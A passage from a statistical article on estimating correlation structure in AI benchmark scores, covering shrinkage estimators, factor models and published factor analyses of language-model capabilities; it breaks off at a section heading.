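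Their real data came from the bacterium *E. coli*, with $p = 102$ genes measured at eight time points after the bacterium was induced to make a foreign protein. The sample correlation matrix had rank 8, meaning eight non-zero eigenvalues. (Eight centred samples would allow only seven, so the analysis presumably included the pooled sample from before induction.) The estimated shrinkage intensity was 0.18. The shrunken matrix had full rank, and its condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) was 386.6.

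These two figures also show how strongly the genes moved together. Shrinkage turns a zero eigenvalue into $w$, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0.18 and the largest must be about 70. Before shrinkage, the largest was about 85 and the eigenvalues summed to 102, so a single direction accounted for about five sixths of the variance. This is why the intensity was so low despite the tiny sample.

### What stays the same

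Shrinking a correlation matrix $R$ towards the identity with intensity $w$ gives $R^* = wI + (1-w)R$. For any $w$ below 1, shrinkage leaves three properties of the matrix unchanged.

The eigenvectors are the same. If $Rv = \lambda v$, then

$$R^*v = wv + (1-w)\lambda v = \left[w + (1-w)\lambda\right]v,$$

so $v$ is also an eigenvector of $R^*$. The argument works in reverse too, so $R^*$ has no new ones. The new eigenvalue increases with the old one, which keeps the eigenvectors in the same order. Principal component analysis, which uses the eigenvectors as composite scores, gives exactly the same composites before and after shrinkage.

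Shrinkage multiplies every correlation by $1 - w$, so their ranking stays the same. The most correlated pair remains the most correlated, even if its high correlation is due to chance. Average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average correlation, also builds the same tree.

The number of eigenvalues above 1 is the same. Subtracting 1 from the new eigenvalue gives

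$$\lambda^* - 1 = (1-w)(\lambda - 1),$$

which is positive exactly when $\lambda$ is above 1. The old rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 therefore gives the same count, right or wrong.

Multiplying every correlation by the same factor doesn't change their order, but a fixed cut-off can hide this. Schäfer and Strimmer linked two *E. coli* genes if their shrunken correlation was beyond ±0.8, which gave a network with 58 links. They had multiplied every correlation by 0.82, so shrinkage only made the criterion stricter, and a cut-off of ±0.976 on the original correlations would have given the same network.

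### What changes

Zero eigenvalues become $w$, so the matrix has an inverse. Large eigenvalues fall and small ones rise, which changes the share of variance that each direction appears to explain. The three-benchmark example shows all of this:

| | Sample correlation matrix | Shrunken, $w = 0.43$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.86, 0.71, 0.43 |
| Variance share of leading direction | 83% | 62% |
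| Eigenvalues above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse exists | no | yes |

The shrunken matrix is invertible, which makes it useful for prediction and regression, but its smallest eigenvalue is positive only because of the target. The three models' scores are still consistent with algebra minus coding plus reading being exactly constant. Ledoit and Wolf found in their simulations that the shrunken matrix was better conditioned than the population matrix, by a factor of two to five in one set. So if two benchmarks are near-duplicates, the shrunken matrix will tend to understate how similar they are.

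### Noise and a general factor in the 20-model panel

In the earlier panel of 20 models and 100 benchmarks, if the benchmarks are unrelated, the true correlation matrix is the identity and the best shrinkage intensity is 1. Schäfer and Strimmer's formula gives an intensity of about 0.95 for normally distributed scores. This lowers the largest eigenvalue from about 10.5 to 1.5, so the leading direction no longer seems to explain a tenth of the variance, and it removes nearly all of the error. But the nineteen eigenvalues that were non-zero before shrinkage are all still above 1.

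Now suppose that every population correlation is 0.56, as a strong general factor would produce. For normal data the sampling variance of a correlation $r$ is about $(1-r^2)^2/(n-1)$, which is 0.025 here. The squared distance from the target is $0.56^2 = 0.314$ per correlation. The best intensity is therefore

$$w = \frac{0.025}{0.314 + 0.025} = 0.07.$$

Shrinkage can remove only 7% of the squared error, because it applies one intensity to the whole matrix. Nearly all of the distance between the sample matrix and the identity comes from the general factor, which is real, and a larger intensity would distort it. The standard deviation of each correlation falls only from 0.16 to 0.15.

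Shrinkage therefore barely reduces the noise that hides smaller groups of benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks in one group correlate at 0.66 instead of 0.56. Shrinkage reduces this 0.10 difference to 0.093 and reduces the noise in the same proportion. Forcing the shrinkage intensity up to 0.5 would halve both, so the group would be just as hard to detect.

Schäfer and Strimmer's formula also overestimates the intensity in this case, giving about 0.18 when the optimum is 0.07. Their variance estimate treats the benchmarks' standard deviations as known constants, an error they describe as slight and generally negligible. The resulting variance is roughly $(1+r^2)/(n-1)$, which is right for a covariance of standardised variables but nearly three times too large for correlations of 0.56, because dividing by the sample standard deviations cancels part of the noise. By a rough calculation, an intensity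 of 0.18 would make the expected squared error of the correlations 10 to 25% higher than with no shrinkage.

Ledoit and Wolf's proof doesn't fit a strong general factor very well either. In *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, Bartz and Müller showed that the proof limits how fast the eigenvalues can grow as variables are added, and that real data often exceed this limit. A general factor exceeds it because its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks. Bartz and Müller proved consistency without restricting the covariance structure and proposed orthogonal complement shrinkage, which shrinks all but the leading directions. In the panel, this would allow a small correction for the general factor and a large one for everything else.

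### The target partly decides the answer

Another way to protect a general factor is to put it in the target. Schäfer and Strimmer list six common targets for covariance matrices. Applied to a correlation matrix, three reduce to the identity, which assumes that the benchmarks are unrelated. Two others replace every correlation with the sample average, which assumes a single general factor that affects all benchmarks equally. The last sets every correlation to 1. Ledoit and Wolf introduced the constant-correlation and perfect-correlation targets for stock returns, which also tend to rise and fall together.

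The example below divides the 100 benchmarks into ten categories of ten to show how much the choice of target matters. Benchmarks again correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so the true gap is 0.11. The table gives the best intensity for each target and the average gap that remains after shrinkage, assuming normal scores and independent models.

| Target | Models | Best intensity | Remaining gap |
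|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 20 | 0.03 | 0.107 |
| Constant correlation | 20 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Identity | 200 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| Constant correlation | 200 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

With 20 models, shrinking towards constant correlation removes about 60% of the squared error, compared with 3% for shrinking towards the identity. But it also nearly eliminates the difference between correlations within and across categories. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs lie within a category, so the error of 0.1 on those pairs is outweighed by the reduction in noise across all pairs. If an evaluator shrank towards constant correlation and then concluded that the benchmarks measure one thing, that conclusion would come mostly from the choice of target.

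The identity target preserves the gap, but that doesn't make it neutral, because the gap is still obscured by noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12 per correlation. The constant-correlation target can change the eigenvectors, but it preserves the ranking of the correlations because it moves each one the same fraction of the way towards the same value. Neither target makes it easier to tell which pairs belong together.

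Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, derived the best weights for a very broad class of fixed targets, including when variables outnumber observations. They point out that a Bayesian can read the target as a prior assumption. In genomics, Guillemot and Jelizarow's *Package 'SHIP'* provides software that builds targets from known functional groups of genes. An evaluator could do the same with benchmark categories by shrinking all within-category correlations towards one average and all the others towards another. If the categories are right, this uses the data well, because each average pools many noisy correlations. But if a benchmark is mislabelled, this pulls it towards the wrong category, which hides the mistake.

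Bartz, Höhne and Müller (2014) combine several targets and estimate a weight for each, which gives some protection against a bad target. The method still minimises the total error, so a few related benchmarks have little influence on the weights.

When there are few models, the data can't show whether the structure assumed by a shrinkage target is real. Ledoit and Wolf (2013) make the more general claim that nobody can verify from the data whether an assumed structure, such as a factor model, exists. That seems a bit too strong for a structure as simple as constant correlation, which a large enough sample could contradict, but it is about right for a panel of 20 models. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with different targets and distrust any conclusion about groups that depends on the choice of target.

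### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the average. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, replaced this with a separate correction for each one. Their method keeps the sample eigenvectors $u_i$ and looks for the best eigenvalues to attach to them. For squared error, the best choice is

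$$d_i = u_i^{\top} \Sigma\, u_i,$$

which is the population variance of the composite score that uses the sample eigenvector as its weights.

The population variance along a sample eigenvector generally differs from the population eigenvalue, because the sample eigenvector points in the wrong direction. For the earlier group of six benchmarks that correlate at 0.5, the population eigenvalue is 3.5. The squared cosine between the sample and population eigenvectors is only 0.07, so the composite that the analyst computes has a population variance of $1 + 2.5 \times 0.07$, or about 1.2. This composite appears to explain 10.5% of the variance in the sample but would explain 1.2% in an unlimited number of new models, while the real factor explains 3.5%.

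$\Sigma$ is unknown, so the $d_i$ have to be estimated. In outline, the 2013 version of the method works as follows:

1. Guess a set of population eigenvalues.
2. Use an extension of the Marchenko–Pastur law to calculate the sample eigenvalues that the guess would produce.
3. Adjust the guess until the calculated eigenvalues match the observed ones as closely as possible.
4. From the fitted population eigenvalues, calculate the variance $d_i$ that belongs with each sample eigenvector.

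The 2012 theory covered only tables with fewer variables ($p$) than observations ($n$). The 2013 paper extended it to wider tables, but the proofs exclude the case where $p/n$ approaches 1.

Ledoit and Wolf say that linear shrinkage already captures most of the possible improvement when $p/n$ is large or the population eigenvalues are close together. When $p/n$ is small or the eigenvalues are widely dispersed, it hardly helps, and nonlinear shrinkage can do much better. In their simulations, nonlinear shrinkage rarely did worse than linear shrinkage, and then only slightly. *Mens* (2026) makes the theoretical point that linear shrinkage is suboptimal whenever the population eigenvalues are not all equal, because it applies the same straight-line formula to each.

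A panel of benchmarks with a general factor has widely dispersed eigenvalues but also a large $p/n$, so the rule of thumb gives no clear answer. In the example with all correlations at 0.56, every population eigenvalue except the largest is 0.44. Of the corresponding 99 sample eigenvalues, 81 are zero and the other 18 range from roughly 0.7 to 4.6. Linear shrinkage with an intensity of 0.07 leaves all 99 between 0.07 and 4.3. An ideal nonlinear correction would set them all to about 0.45 while barely changing the general factor.

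That would be a large gain in accuracy, and it requires no assumption of constant correlation. But the correction works by flattening everything outside the leading direction, so it would also flatten any group factor in the panel that was too weak to stand out from the noise.

### The best correction depends on the error measure

All this assumes that the analyst wants to minimise squared error. Donoho and colleagues worked out the best correction for 26 error measures, in the setting where a few factors stand out from equal noise and $p/n$ is at most 1. They found that the best correction depends strongly on the measure.

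Suppose a table has as many models as benchmarks, and one factor has a population eigenvalue of $L = 3$. Its sample eigenvalue will be about 4.5, clearly above the noise range, which ends at 4. The squared cosine $c^2$ is 0.5, and so is $s^2 = 1 - c^2$. Four common error measures then lead to four different corrections:

| What the analyst minimises | Best corrected eigenvalue | Here |
|---|---|---|
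| The largest error in any direction (operator norm) | $L$ | 3 |
| The sum of squared errors (Frobenius norm) | $c^2L + s^2$ | 2 |
| Stein's loss, which involves the inverse of the population matrix | $L/(c^2 + s^2L)$ | 1.5 |
| The sum of the absolute errors over directions (nuclear norm) | $\max(1 + (L-1)(1 - 2s^2),\, 1)$ | 1 |

A corrected value of 1 means that the estimate treats the factor as pure noise. So the same detectable factor keeps its full strength under one error measure and disappears under another. *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model* (2018) gives a more extreme case, in which the error measure is based on the condition number and the best estimate is sometimes the identity matrix, even when the sample eigenvalues are clearly too large to be noise.

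An eigenvalue that shrinkage has reduced to the noise level is therefore weak evidence against a factor. The first correction undoes the upward bias, so it is the one to use for estimating how strong the factor is, while the second is suited to estimating how much variance the estimated composite captures. None of the four corrections in the table improves the estimated direction of a factor, and all of them set the eigenvalue of any factor below the detection threshold to 1.

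### Newer estimators

Recent work suggests that further improving the eigenvalue correction would gain little. *Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) proves, for its own error measure, that no estimator that keeps the sample eigenvectors can beat the ideal nonlinear correction in the limit. It also shows that Ledoit and Wolf's direct formula from 2020, which avoids the fitting steps above, performs as well as that correction in the limit.

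*Symmetry-Aware Convex Shrinkage for High-Dimensional Covariance Estimation* (2026) reports that the formula breaks down numerically when exact dependencies between variables produce zero eigenvalues, unless the software takes the rank of the matrix into account. A score table has such a dependency if one column is the average of several others, as an overall index often is.

To do better, an estimator has to change the eigenvectors. In *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026) do this with a neural network that learns to turn random noise gradually into data resembling the sample. They stop training before the network can reproduce the sample exactly, then compute the covariance matrix from many generated points. In synthetic tests, the estimated eigenvectors came closer to the true ones. On brain scans with twice as many variables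 as observations, the method predicted held-out data better than Ledoit and Wolf's linear shrinkage.

This removes a real limitation of the classical methods, but it is hard to say how much it would help with benchmark scores. The panel has five benchmarks per model, not two, and only 20 models. Chalvidal and colleagues suggest two ways to decide when to stop training. One of them needs held-out data, and in their experiments they held out 30 observations for it, more than the whole panel contains. The network also learns only from the observed scores, so any improvement in the directions has to come from the smoothness the method imposes. As with a target, 20 models would provide little data for checking whether the smoothness assumption is right.

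## Factor analysis with few AI models

Using the constant-correlation target amounts to assuming that one variable, shared equally by every benchmark, produces all the correlations. Factor analysis makes the more general assumption that a few factors produce them, and it estimates how strongly each benchmark reflects each factor.

### The model and its parameters

Write $x_{ij}$ for the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. With $k$ factors,

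$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + u_{ij}.$$

Here $f_{i1}$ is model $i$'s position on factor 1, and the loading $\lambda_{j1}$ is the strength with which benchmark $j$ reflects that factor. The last term, $u_{ij}$, is whatever only benchmark $j$ picks up, including measurement error. In the basic version the factors have variance one, and the factors and the benchmark-specific terms are all uncorrelated with one another. The covariance matrix is then

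$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi,$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, with a row per benchmark and a column per factor, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of benchmark-specific variances. If two benchmarks load on a single factor at 0.8 and 0.7, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

For 100 benchmarks and three factors, the factor model has 300 loadings and 100 specific variances. Three of these numbers are redundant (the next part explains why), which leaves 397 unknowns. An unrestricted covariance matrix has 5,050 unknowns (100 variances and 4,950 covariances), more than the 2,000 scores in the 20-model panel. The factor model has fewer unknowns only because it assumes that three factors explain every correlation.

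Small samples can produce correlations that no one-factor model fits. In the three-model table at the start, algebra and coding correlate at 0.87, coding and reading at 0.87, and algebra and reading at 0.5. With one factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the square of coding's loading is the product of its two correlations divided by the third, or 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The factor would have to explain 150% of the variance in coding, leaving a specific variance of −0.5. This is called a Heywood case, and it can mean that the sample is too small or that the model is wrong.

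### Rotation

Different sets of factors can fit the same correlations exactly. The example below has four benchmarks and two alternative pairs of factors.

| | Set A: factor 1 | Set A: factor 2 | Set B: factor 1 | Set B: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Reading | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Summarising | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

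In set A, algebra and coding correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and algebra and reading at 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33. Set B gives the same two correlations. An analyst would report a general ability plus a contrast between technical and verbal tasks from set A, but a technical ability and a verbal ability, with no general factor, from set B.

Set B is set A rotated by 45 degrees. For any rotation matrix $Q$, $(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$, because a rotation times its transpose is the identity. Three factors can be rotated in three independent ways, so three of the 400 parameters above are redundant. More data wouldn't help us choose between the two sets, because both fit even the exact population matrix equally well.

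Software picks a rotation for convenience. Varimax, for example, produces loadings that tend to be either large or close to zero, because analysts find these easier to name. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate, which adds solutions with the same fit. A name such as "reasoning" therefore needs evidence from outside the correlation matrix. For instance, an evaluator could train a model on reasoning problems and check whether its score on that factor rises while its scores on the other factors stay the same.

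### Strong factors plus a sparse remainder

The basic model also forces every correlation that the factors don't explain to be zero. If the five deception benchmarks share something that the three factors miss, the model has no room for it. Fan, Liao and Mincheva (2012), in *Large Covariance Estimation by Thresholding Principal Orthogonal Complements*, relax this assumption with an estimator called POET, short for "Principal Orthogonal complEment Thresholding". It works in four steps:

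1. Find the leading eigenvectors of the sample matrix and treat them as the factors.
2. Subtract their contribution, which leaves a remainder matrix.
3. Set the small off-diagonal entries of the remainder to zero.
4. Add the factors' contribution back.

The theory requires each factor to be pervasive, meaning that it affects a non-negligible share of the variables no matter how many are added. This raises the factor's eigenvalue far above the noise. The theory also requires the covariance left after removing the factors to be sparse, with few sizeable entries in any row. Under these conditions, the estimated covariance matrix has a well-behaved inverse even when variables far outnumber observations.

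With few models, the cut-off can remove most of the correlations within small groups of benchmarks. In Fan and colleagues' theory, the cut-off for the remainder is a constant times $1/\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{\ln p / n}$, and this expression equals 0.58 for the 20-model panel. The earlier example has ten categories of ten benchmarks, which correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. After removing the general factor, two benchmarks from the same category still correlate at (0.79 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.34. If the constant is one and the cut-off applies to the remainder's correlations, only about one in ten of the 450 same-category pairs would be kept, along with nearly 30 pairs that pass by chance. With 200 models, the cut-off falls to 0.25, and over 90% of the same-category pairs would be kept, along with one or two chance pairs. Fan and colleagues' simulations used 300 observations.

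*Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) adds shrinkage to POET to correct the upward bias of the leading eigenvalues. *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices* (2015) notes that POET tolerates too many factors, so an analyst can choose a generous number. That holds for the accuracy of the covariance matrix, but it doesn't show that the extra factors are real.

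### More benchmarks or more models

Adding benchmarks helps to locate each model on a strong factor. Suppose every benchmark loads at 0.75 on a general factor, which gives the correlations of 0.56 used earlier and leaves a specific variance of 0.44. Averaging a model's scores over $p$ benchmarks averages out the specific parts, so if the loadings are known, the standard error of the model's position is

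$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44}{0.56\,p}}.$$

This is 0.28 standard deviations of the factor with 10 benchmarks, and 0.09 with 100. The number of models doesn't appear in the formula.

Loadings become more precise with more models, but not with more benchmarks. If the analyst knew every model's position on the factor exactly, a benchmark's loading $\lambda$ would be its correlation with those positions, with a standard error of about $(1-\lambda^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ models. With 20 models, the standard error is 0.10 for a loading of 0.75 and 0.19 for a loading of 0.4. With 100 models, the errors are 0.04 and 0.08. Adding a hundred benchmarks to the 20-model sample would not reduce its errors, because each loading is estimated separately from the same 20 models.

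Fan and colleagues prove a general version. Their bound on the largest loading error contains the term $\sqrt{\ln p/n}$, which does not shrink as benchmarks are added. Their bound on the error in positions contains $n^{1/4}/\sqrt{p}$, which does shrink, and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which does not. Adding benchmarks alone therefore can't bring this bound to zero when the loadings also have to be estimated.

Only some benchmarks share a group factor, and benchmarks outside the group don't help estimate it. If five benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.68 with the rest, the group factor accounts for 0.11 of each one's variance, and 0.21 is specific to that benchmark. Even if the loadings are known exactly, an estimate of a model's position on the group factor from the five scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/(5 \times 0.11)} = 0.62$ standard deviations.

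### Sparse Bayesian factor models

*Bayesian inference of the number of factors in gene-expression analysis* analyses studies of people exposed to viruses. It states that reliable inference needs strong restrictions on the model when there are tens of thousands of genes and few samples.

The usual restriction is sparsity, the assumption that most genes have a loading of exactly zero on any given factor. Bayesian methods express this assumption through a prior (a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data) that gives each loading a good chance of being zero. *Cross-Study Projections of Genomic Biomarkers* uses such a model on tumours and treats the genes with non-zero loadings on a factor as a group, much as a clustering method would. *Posterior contraction in sparse Bayesian factor models for massive covariance matrices* (Pati, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2014) proves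 that models with priors of this type can estimate the covariance matrix consistently with more variables than samples, provided that the true matrix is suitably sparse.

Sparsity gives the analyst real information, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose five of the panel's 100 benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and everything else is unrelated. For normal scores, the likelihood ratio in favour of the true group, compared with no group at all, is typically

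$$\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\ln\det R\right),$$

where $R$ is the group's 5 × 5 correlation matrix. With 20 models this is about 8 million to one. But there are 75 million ways to choose five benchmarks out of 100, so the evidence may not be enough to single out the right one. With 40 models the ratio is over 100 trillion to one, which is plenty. The leading eigenvector does much worse: with 40 models its squared cosine with the group's true direction is only 0.17.

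A general factor makes the search harder. If benchmarks in the group correlate at 0.79 against a background of 0.68, the correlation left after removing the general factor is 0.34. With 20 models, that gives a ratio of only about 2,000 to one, and it would take about 46 models to reach 75 million to one. The general factor also violates the sparsity assumption, since nearly every benchmark loads on it. Fan and colleagues contrast sparse loadings, which keep the eigenvalues bounded, with the pervasive factors in their own model, which make the eigenvalues grow. A sensible model for benchmark scores would probably have one dense factor and several sparse ones.

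Some Bayesian models also estimate the number of factors. *Robust Sparse Bayesian Infinite Factor Models* (2020) describes one that Bhattacharya and Dunson proposed in 2011. Its prior is meant to shrink each successive factor's loadings more than the last, by multiplying their precision (the reciprocal of their variance) by another random number. The algorithm drops any factors whose loadings are all close to zero. If there are none, it adds new factors.

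*A note on the multiplicative gamma process* (2016) points out that the average precision can rise from factor to factor without guaranteeing that the loadings shrink more strongly. The random multipliers follow a gamma distribution with parameter $a_2$. Their mean is $a_2$, but the mean of their reciprocals is $1/(a_2 - 1)$. If $a_2 = 1.5$, the expected precision grows by half with each factor, while the expected variance of the loadings doubles. An analyst who chose this setting to favour few factors would get a prior that partly works against that aim, and a small sample would do little to correct it.

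### Three factors from 29 models

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark suite. The models, which include GPT-3 and its InstructGPT variants, were released between 2020 and early 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56.

A plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four factors. The Hull method, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, indicated three. Burnell and colleagues then estimated the loadings by maximum likelihood, with an oblique rotation, and named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total before rounding. They conclude that language model capabilities are "not monolithic".

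The factor names came from tasks that the first author, a cognitive scientist, had labelled by the main ability they require. Some tasks fit the names well. The mathematics test GSM8K loads at 0.96 on reasoning, and the summarisation task XSUM loads at 0.91 on comprehension. But the two highest loadings on reasoning belong to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and BBQ, the social bias test. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models have to reason about these questions instead of relying on stored knowledge. This is possible, but the loadings can't confirm it.

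A bigger problem is that three InstructGPT models account for most of the variation on two of the factors. Two versions of the largest InstructGPT model score 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning. The next-highest model scores 1.04, and the other 26 lie between −0.60 and 0.61. Squaring and adding the published scores shows that these two closely related models account for 78% of the variation on the reasoning factor. The smallest InstructGPT model, with a score of −4.00, accounts for 56% of the variation on the language modelling factor. So the reasoning factor may mostly reflect tasks on which the two large InstructGPT models did exceptionally well.

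### What the fit measures mean

Burnell and colleagues call the fit "somewhat poor" and attribute this to the small sample. They report three measures, all of which start from $\chi^2$, a statistic for the mismatch between the observed covariance matrix and the one that the model implies. In a large sample, a correct model has an average $\chi^2$ equal to its degrees of freedom $d$, the number of variances and covariances minus the number of parameters. For 27 tasks and three factors, $d = 378 - 105 = 273$. With a subscript 0 for a baseline model in which all the tasks are unrelated, the measures are

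$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - d}{d\,(n-1)}}, \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - d}{\chi^2_0 - d_0}, \qquad \text{TLI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2/d - 1}{\chi^2_0/d_0 - 1}.$$

RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove, and TLI is a similar measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily. A common standard is an RMSEA of at most 0.08 and a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues found an RMSEA of 0.26, a CFI of 0.70 and a TLI of 0.61, which imply a $\chi^2$ of about 800.

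The small sample explains much of the poor fit. When there are nearly as many tasks as AI models, $\chi^2$ is inflated even if the factor model is correct. A rough calculation, assuming normally distributed scores, gives a $\chi^2$ of about 590, an RMSEA near 0.2 and a CFI near 0.8 for 29 independent AI models that truly follow three factors. The usual cut-offs would reject the correct factor model. The observed fit is even worse, which could reflect missing factors, the outlying InstructGPT models or related models in the sample. With so few AI models, the fit measures can neither support nor refute the three-factor solution.

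### The Bayesian check

Burnell and colleagues also ran a Bayesian factor analysis because they considered Bayesian methods "much more robust to small sample sizes". The method estimates the number of factors and assigns each task to at most one of them. It also found three factors and grouped the tasks similarly.

The paper names the LSAT task, based on the American law school admission test, as the main exception. It loads at 0.46 on reasoning in the maximum-likelihood solution, but the Bayesian method leaves it out of all three factors. The solutions also differ on Dyck, a task about matching brackets, which loads most strongly on language modelling in one (0.45) and belongs to comprehension in the other (0.59). The loading on comprehension falls from 0.84 to 0.33 for the film-review task IMDB and from 0.85 to 0.47 for the news-summarisation task CNN/DailyMail.

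The argument for robustness is partly right, because Bayesian inference doesn't rely on large-sample approximations and a good prior can prevent absurd estimates. But the Bayesian analysis used the same 29 models as the conventional one, so their agreement is weak evidence. With 29 models, a loading of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14. If the prior is vague, with a standard deviation of 1, the data get 98% of the weight, so the Bayesian estimate nearly has to match the conventional one. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the data get a third of the weight and the result depends mostly on the prior. In both cases, we can't infer what loadings another 29 models would produce, and the two large InstructGPT models are as influential in the Bayesian analysis as in the conventional one.

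The three factors are also compatible with a general factor. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22. By the same calculation as in the algebra, coding and reading example, comprehension's loading on a single factor behind all three would be $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.51/0.22}$, or almost exactly 1. Comprehension could therefore be a general ability. This is only a possibility, because the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

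### A dominant factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) did report a general factor with a larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face model repository, many of them slight variations on one another. They used a clustering algorithm to remove near-duplicates and also dropped one duplicate entry and models no longer on the site, which left 2,415. They then treated models with similar names and the same number of parameters as duplicates, which left 591.

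The 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four narrower ones, based on a theory of human intelligence. That model failed because two of the narrower factors had negative variances, an impossible result like the one in the three-benchmark example. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, suggested one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.81. A two-factor model had a TLI of 0.87, a correlation of 0.78 between the factors, and an implausible loading of 1.07.

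The final model has a general factor for all 12 tests plus a group factor for knowledge and reading. It also allows three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons outside the factors, one of them because the software indicated that this would improve the fit. The model has a CFI of 0.984, a TLI of 0.977 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The general factor explains 66% of the variance, and its average loading is 0.81.

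With 591 models and 12 tests, sampling noise is a minor concern if the models are close to independent, and the choice of tests matters more. Nine of the 12 tests come from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge scores correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so they're practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

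Ilić and Gignac revised their factor model and then judged its fit on the same data. They got similar results with samples of 1,599 and 2,415 AI models, so the result doesn't depend on how strictly they removed duplicates. But these samples overlap with the sample of 591, so they don't show whether the result would hold for new AI models.

### Eight factors from 60 models

Maimon and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *IQ Test for LLMs*, found eight factors in 60 instruction-tuned models and 44 tasks. They chose the number by keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and requiring them to explain 85% of the variance. The same eigenvalue rule would keep all 19 non-zero directions in a panel of unrelated benchmarks. Two language models proposed names for the factors, and the researchers edited the names. Some factors are weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is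 0.38, so the factor explains 14% of the variance in the task with that loading.

Of the three studies, the one by Maimon and colleagues did the most to check its result. Removing any single task rotated the factor solution by at most 2.4 degrees. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated it by less than 14 degrees in each of five runs. Maimon and colleagues treat rotations of up to 25 degrees as strong similarity.

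However, each reduced sample of 42 models is drawn from the original 60, so the two solutions share most of their noise. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, solutions from two independent panels of 60 would differ about 2.2 times as much, or by up to 30 degrees. The researchers also rotated each new solution to match the original before comparing them. This is a reasonable way to compare the spaces that the factors span, but it can't confirm the original rotation or the factor names that depend on it.

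In one test, Maimon and colleagues estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The normalised squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones, depending on how many they held out. They take this to mean that newer models vary within the same set of capabilities. But an error three to four times larger seems equally compatible with a change in the factors themselves.

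Chatbot Arena rates models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings. A plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86.

Several tasks appear in both this study and that of Burnell and colleagues, so we can check whether different models produce the same groupings.

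| Task | Burnell and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Comprehension (0.91) | Long documents (0.86) |
| QuAC | Comprehension (0.60) | Long documents (0.80) |
| HellaSwag | Comprehension (0.88) | General language understanding (0.79) |
| BoolQ | Comprehension (0.72) | Specialist knowledge (0.84) |
| GSM8K | Reasoning (0.96) | Specialist knowledge (0.46), precision (0.39) |
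| MMLU | Reasoning (0.64), comprehension (0.45) | Entailment and bias (0.64) |
| BBQ | Reasoning (1.01) | Entailment and bias (0.73) |
| BLiMP | Language modelling (0.80) | Entailment and bias (0.57) |

Some differences are expected, because eight factors divide the tasks more finely than three. Comprehension splits into three parts, and XSum and QuAC stay together, as do MMLU and BBQ. But a finer division can't explain why BLiMP, a grammar test, now shares a factor with MMLU and BBQ, or why BoolQ now shares one with GSM8K, when the earlier study separated them. The two studies scored some tasks differently and used different kinds of models, so these changes don't prove that either solution is wrong. Still, an evaluator who used the 2023 factors to decide which benchmarks were redundant would have made some different choices using the factors found two years later.

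## Methods for counting the dimensions in a score table

Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Maimon and colleagues found eight, using different data and different rules for deciding how many to keep. Some rules count the factors that several benchmarks share, while others count the directions in which models vary independently. The panel of 20 models and 100 unrelated benchmarks is a useful test of both kinds of rule because we know the right answers: there are no shared factors and 100 independent directions.

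### Eigenvalues above 1 and the share of variance

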